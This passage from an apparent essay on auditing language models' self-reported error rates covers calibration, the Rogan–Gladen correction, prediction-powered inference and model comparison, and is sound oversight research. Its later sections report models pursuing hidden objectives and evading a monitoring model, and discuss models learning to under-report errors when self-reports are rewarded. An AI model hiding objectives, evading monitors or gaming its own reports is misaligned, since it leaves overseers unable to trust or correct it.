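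An overseer therefore has to set a separate threshold for each model, as Sun and colleagues also recommend. The overseer can label a sample of a model's claims as right or wrong, sort them by confidence, and find the score below which a chosen share of the wrong ones fall, such as 80%. In this example, catching 80% of the errors would mean checking 52% of the lenient model's claims and 45% of the strict model's. The lenient model would have to flag more than twice as many claims as it does now, and the strict model slightly fewer.

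This matters even more when one team checks both models. With 1,000 claims from each model, the team would make 731 checks and find 513 errors if it checked every flagged claim. It could instead use labeled samples to convert each model's confidence into the chance that a claim is wrong, then check the 731 claims most likely to be wrong. It would then check 443 claims from the lenient model and 288 from the strict one, and find about 566 errors.

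Setting thresholds in this way requires confidence scores. Scores also help when time is short. If the team could check only 238 of the strict model's claims, the 238 most doubtful would include about 190 errors. With labels alone, the team would have to choose 238 at random from the 493 flagged claims and would find about 145 errors.

### When to withhold an answer

Cacioli tested how much the accuracy of small open models on trivia improves if they answer only the half of the questions on which their token probabilities are highest. The last two columns of this table follow from the published accuracies.

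| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, confident half | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base version) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 23% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 29% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 36% | 73% |

All three models became much more accurate, but they also withheld many right answers. Gemma-2 withheld more than a third of its right answers and still gave a larger share of its wrong ones than either Llama model did.

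These three models and Mistral rank in the same order by gain in accuracy as by the share of uncertainty that confidence removed. This is limited evidence, because two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and both quantities come from the same answers and confidence scores, so they ought to be related.

The gain also depends on how much room a model has to improve. With perfect confidence scores, the base version of Llama would have gained 48 points and Gemma-2 would have gained 37. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved 59% of its possible gain, the base version 55%, and Gemma-2 47%.

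An overseer can withhold the least confident half of a model's answers without calibrated confidence scores, but withholding every answer below a set probability requires calibration. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and withholding scores zero. Answering then scores better than withholding, on average, only when the chance of being right is above 80%. A model whose answers at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time will answer far too often, even if it ranks its answers well. Recalibrating it on a labeled sample would fix this.

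Servajean and Servajean point out that a system that acts on its own has to assess its uncertainty and adjust its decisions, while one that advises people also has to communicate that uncertainty. The models they tested became more reluctant to give an answer when the prompt described it as risky, so a prompt can make a model more cautious. An overseer should still count the right and wrong answers the model withholds, because the warning doesn't determine how far the model's threshold for answering moves.

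### How many errors a model makes

A team that checks the most doubtful claims first can't estimate the overall error rate from its results. In the strict model's output, 61% of flagged claims are wrong, compared with 36% of all claims. Estimating the overall rate requires labels for a random sample of claims.

With 200 labeled claims from the strict model, the estimate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 43%. That assumes the claims are independent. Claims from the same response are often right or wrong together, so it is better to spread the sample across many responses, with only a few claims from each.

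The same 200 labels also show how often the model flags its wrong claims (H) and its sound ones (F). The overseer can then use the earlier formula, (R − F)/(H − F), to correct the self-reported rate R for all of the model's output. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language models that grade other models. The same mathematics applies to self-audits because a fallible grader gives yes-or-no labels in both cases.

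The correction removes the bias, but it usually gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the self-reports and counting the wrong claims. Of 200 claims from the strict model, about 72 would be wrong and 128 sound, so the estimates of H and F would both be rough. Dividing by H − F, which is 0.54 here, magnifies their errors. The corrected rate has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 3.4 for the count.

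Choi and colleagues found the same problem when models graded one another's answers to exam questions. Even under favorable assumptions, the correction would have needed fewer human labels than direct counting in only six of 56 pairs of grader and graded model. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct counting.

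The correction can give impossible results when there are very few labels of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried it on film recommendations with three labeled examples of items outside the catalog. Three of the four corrected error rates were below zero.

The formula also fails when the grader flags nothing, because H and F are then both zero and the result is zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this situation in a batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions, and concludes that without independent labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

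### Adding self-reports to labeled samples

Prediction-powered inference is a better way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It starts from the errors in the labeled sample, then uses the model's flags to check whether the sample happens to be unusual.

Suppose the strict model flags 49% of 10,000 claims. It flags 52% of a random sample of 200 of them, and people find that 38% of the sample is wrong. The sample has a higher share of flagged claims than the full set, so it probably has a higher share of errors too. The simplest version of the method subtracts the whole 3-point difference from 38%, which gives an estimated error rate of 35% for the full set.

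That adjustment is too large. The strict model's flagged claims are wrong 61% of the time and its unflagged claims 12% of the time, a difference of 49 points. An excess of 3 points in flags should therefore add only about 1.5 points of errors. A tuned version, PPI++, makes this smaller adjustment and gives 36.5%.

The next table compares the methods for the strict model with 200 labels, assuming the model has also graded a very large number of unlabeled claims.

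| Method | Standard error in points |
|---|---|
| Count the wrong claims in the sample | 3.4 |
| Correct the self-reported rate | 5.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simplest version | 3.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 2.9 |

For the strict model, tuning cuts the variance by about a quarter compared with counting, so tuning with 147 labels would be as precise as counting with 200. The reduction equals the square of the correlation between flags and errors. That correlation is 0.51 for the strict model and 0.46 for the lenient model, which gives the lenient model a reduction of about a fifth. Neither model has to flag the right number of errors, because the labels determine the level of the estimate and the flags only correct for an unrepresentative sample.

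Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than even the simplest version of prediction-powered inference, unless the grader is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses, with labels for about 40 to 50 pairs at a time. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 35 to 44 with the simplest version of prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. In some comparisons, the interval based on uncorrected grades never contained the true value.

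An overseer can also use confidence to choose which claims to label. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions into confidence bands and simulated thousands of audits with 200 labels each. Sampling each band in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 points. The usual formula gives about 2.8 points for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from every band gave 4.6 points, because the bands with most of the answers then had too few labels. The method needs bands that differ in accuracy, but the confidence doesn't have to be calibrated.

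Other ways of saving labels give similar results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used one model to help choose which test items to label when evaluating another, and needed about 23% fewer labels on average. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a grader no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of labels needed, and the savings in their experiments were smaller. A model grading itself is probably close to this case, so self-reports can reduce the number of labels an audit needs but can't replace the audit.

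### Which of two models to deploy

With 200 labeled claims from each of the two example models, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the true difference of 12 points would usually be clear. But many real differences are smaller, and detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 2,100 labels per model.

Estimating H and F once and using them for both models would save labels, but in our example it would make the estimated error rates badly wrong. With the average of the two models' rates (64% for H and 17.5% for F), the formula gives an error rate of 14% for the lenient model, whose true rate is 48%, and 68% for the strict model, whose true rate is 36%.

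Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Mistral Large graded biology answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate:

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
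| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse, and its interval did not show the problem. This happened because Mistral could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for Qwen than for Gemma. The gap between its hit and false-alarm rates was 38 points for Qwen and 9 for Gemma. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, identified the better model but exaggerated its lead.

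Checking that the grader treats both models alike isn't a complete safeguard. In mathematics, the difference between Mistral's rates for the two models was small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into an apparent 9-point lead for Qwen.

An overseer can find out which model has the stricter threshold by having both models label the same set of claims with known answers, which is the language-model version of anchoring vignettes. A hundred sound claims would be enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 30%, and the overseer could reuse the set for every new model.

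The shared set measures how models grade, but not how many errors they make in their own writing. Using its H and F to correct a model's self-reported error rate is risky because the model may be more lenient with its own errors, as Jin and colleagues found. With the smallest leniency they measured, the strict model would flag 69% of its own errors instead of 84%. Its self-reported rate would fall from 49% to 44%, and the corrected rate would be 26% instead of 36%.

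The best choice of model also depends on how people will use it. In Cacioli's tests, Gemma-2 was more accurate than Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all questions, but Llama was more accurate when each model answered only the half it was more confident about. AUROC2 helps explain that change, but an overseer can't choose a model by AUROC2 alone. The base version of Llama had the highest AUROC2 of the four models, yet it was less accurate than Gemma-2 both on all questions and on the more confident half.

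### Whether a new version is better

Comparing two versions of a model has the same problem as comparing two models, but it is easier to overlook because the versions share a name. Suppose a new version of the strict model reports an error rate of 40% instead of 49%. If its threshold for flagging a claim hasn't changed, its true error rate has roughly halved, from 36% to 19%. But it could also report 40% without any improvement if its threshold is slightly higher and its false-alarm rate has fallen from 30% to 20%.

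Developers may unintentionally change how a model reports on itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared checkpoints (saved stages of training) of a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. Between an early checkpoint and a later one, its task performance improved modestly, to 0.92. A measure of how faithfully it described its preferences rose sharply, to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe them. A developer who relied on self-reports could mistake this kind of change in reporting for a change in behavior.

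The direct test is to give both versions the same prompts and label a random sample of claims from each. Running every version on the shared set of known claims also helps, because it shows whether the threshold has moved. Having one model grade both versions takes less work and avoids comparing two models' thresholds. But that model may be better at spotting one version's errors, as Mistral was with Qwen's, so you still need some labels from each version. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's rates for each model, the difference between them, and the uncertainty in that difference, and making a weaker claim if the rates are poor or unequal.

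### What happens when self-reports are rewarded?

So far, the model has had no incentive to report a low error rate. That changes if a developer uses self-reported error rates to choose between versions or as a reward in training.

Selecting a model by its self-reported error rate can, on its own, make the reports less useful for finding errors. Imagine several versions of the strict model that all get 36% of their claims wrong and are equally sensitive, but have false-alarm rates between 5% and 30%. Their self-reported error rates would range from 19% to 49%. A developer who picked the version with the lowest rate would get a model that makes just as many errors and fails to flag 56% of them, compared with 16% for the version with the highest rate.

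Training a model to lower this same self-reported rate would probably be worse, because the model can reach zero by never flagging anything. If training rewarded admissions instead, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to flag everything.

A better reward gives one point for each correct label, whether the label is "sound" or "wrong". A model then earns the most by flagging every claim that is more likely to be wrong than right, so the same standard applies to every model. If the lenient and strict models followed this strategy perfectly, they would report error rates of 47% and 31%, which are fairly close to the true rates of 48% and 36% and in the right order. The developer would need reliable labels and would also have to reward good answers, as Park and colleagues did.

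There is good evidence that training can make models admit to things they would otherwise hide. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then said honestly whether its answer was true. They tested it on much longer tasks in which it had instructions it was told not to reveal, such as to book only one airline's flights despite the higher cost.

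Before training, the model always denied having a hidden objective. Afterward, its admissions identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true.) It falsely admitted to an objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none. This is a gain in sensitivity, because a model that had only become more willing to confess would also have confessed when it had no hidden objective.

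The training didn't make the model behave better. The model pursued its hidden objectives about as successfully as before and evaded a monitoring model about as often. More honest reports are valuable, but a developer can't conclude from them that the model behaves better, or from more admissions that it behaves worse.

Li and colleagues used supervised examples instead of rewards and put the hidden objectives in the model's instructions. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer rejected or retrained models because of what they admitted, or whether a model would admit to a goal it had acquired in training.

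*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two ways to separate the report from the behavior. OpenAI researchers trained models to write a confession after the main answer, and the reward for honesty didn't depend on how well the model did the task. *Split Personality Training* instead puts an honest reporter in separate weights that are switched off while the model writes its normal answers, so training the reporter can't change those answers.

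Even with this separation, if a developer trains the main model to produce fewer bad reports, the main model may learn to do things the reporter doesn't notice. The safest practice is to keep some labeled claims out of both training and selection, and to estimate H and F again after every round of training, because earlier estimates may no longer hold.

### The case for relying on self-reports

People who find self-reports useful can fairly object that the reports are improving. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, all but the smallest models described their choices better than chance without special training, and larger models did so more faithfully. If a model flagged 98% of its wrong claims and 1% of its sound ones, roughly the level Li and colleagues reached for hidden objectives, its self-reported error rate would be almost exactly right. Two such models with true error rates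 of 48% and 36% would report 48% and 36%, so an overseer could safely compare them.

That argument is sound, but it requires low false-alarm rates as well as high hit rates. If the lenient and strict models caught all their errors but kept their false-alarm rates of 5% and 30%, they would report 51% and 55%, which is still the wrong order. Good performance on one kind of self-report may not carry over to another. A model can check its instructions for a secret objective by reading them, but deciding whether a claim about someone's apartment is a reasonable inference takes judgment.

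The self-reported rates in MirageBench typically differed from the judged rates by about 15 points (the root mean square over the 12 models). A random sample of only 11 correctly labeled claims per model would have been about as accurate. Some of the 15 points may arise because the audit and the judge had different instructions and lists of claims. Self-reports take less work to collect than labels, and an imperfect number may be better than none, but the comparison suggests that labeling even a very small sample is worthwhile.

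Self-reports are most useful as leads that an overseer can then check. How much they help depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose a model has a hidden objective in 100 of 100,000 runs. If it admits to a hidden objective in 98% of those runs and 1% of the others, the overseer gets 98 true admissions and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of the admissions are true. Investigating those 1,097 runs is still far easier than investigating all 100,000.

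Only two of the runs without an admission would have a hidden objective, or about one in 50,000. That would be very reassuring if the 98% hit rate applied to the objectives the overseer is worried about. To find out, the overseer would have to test the model on known cases of that kind and investigate some runs in which it admitted nothing.
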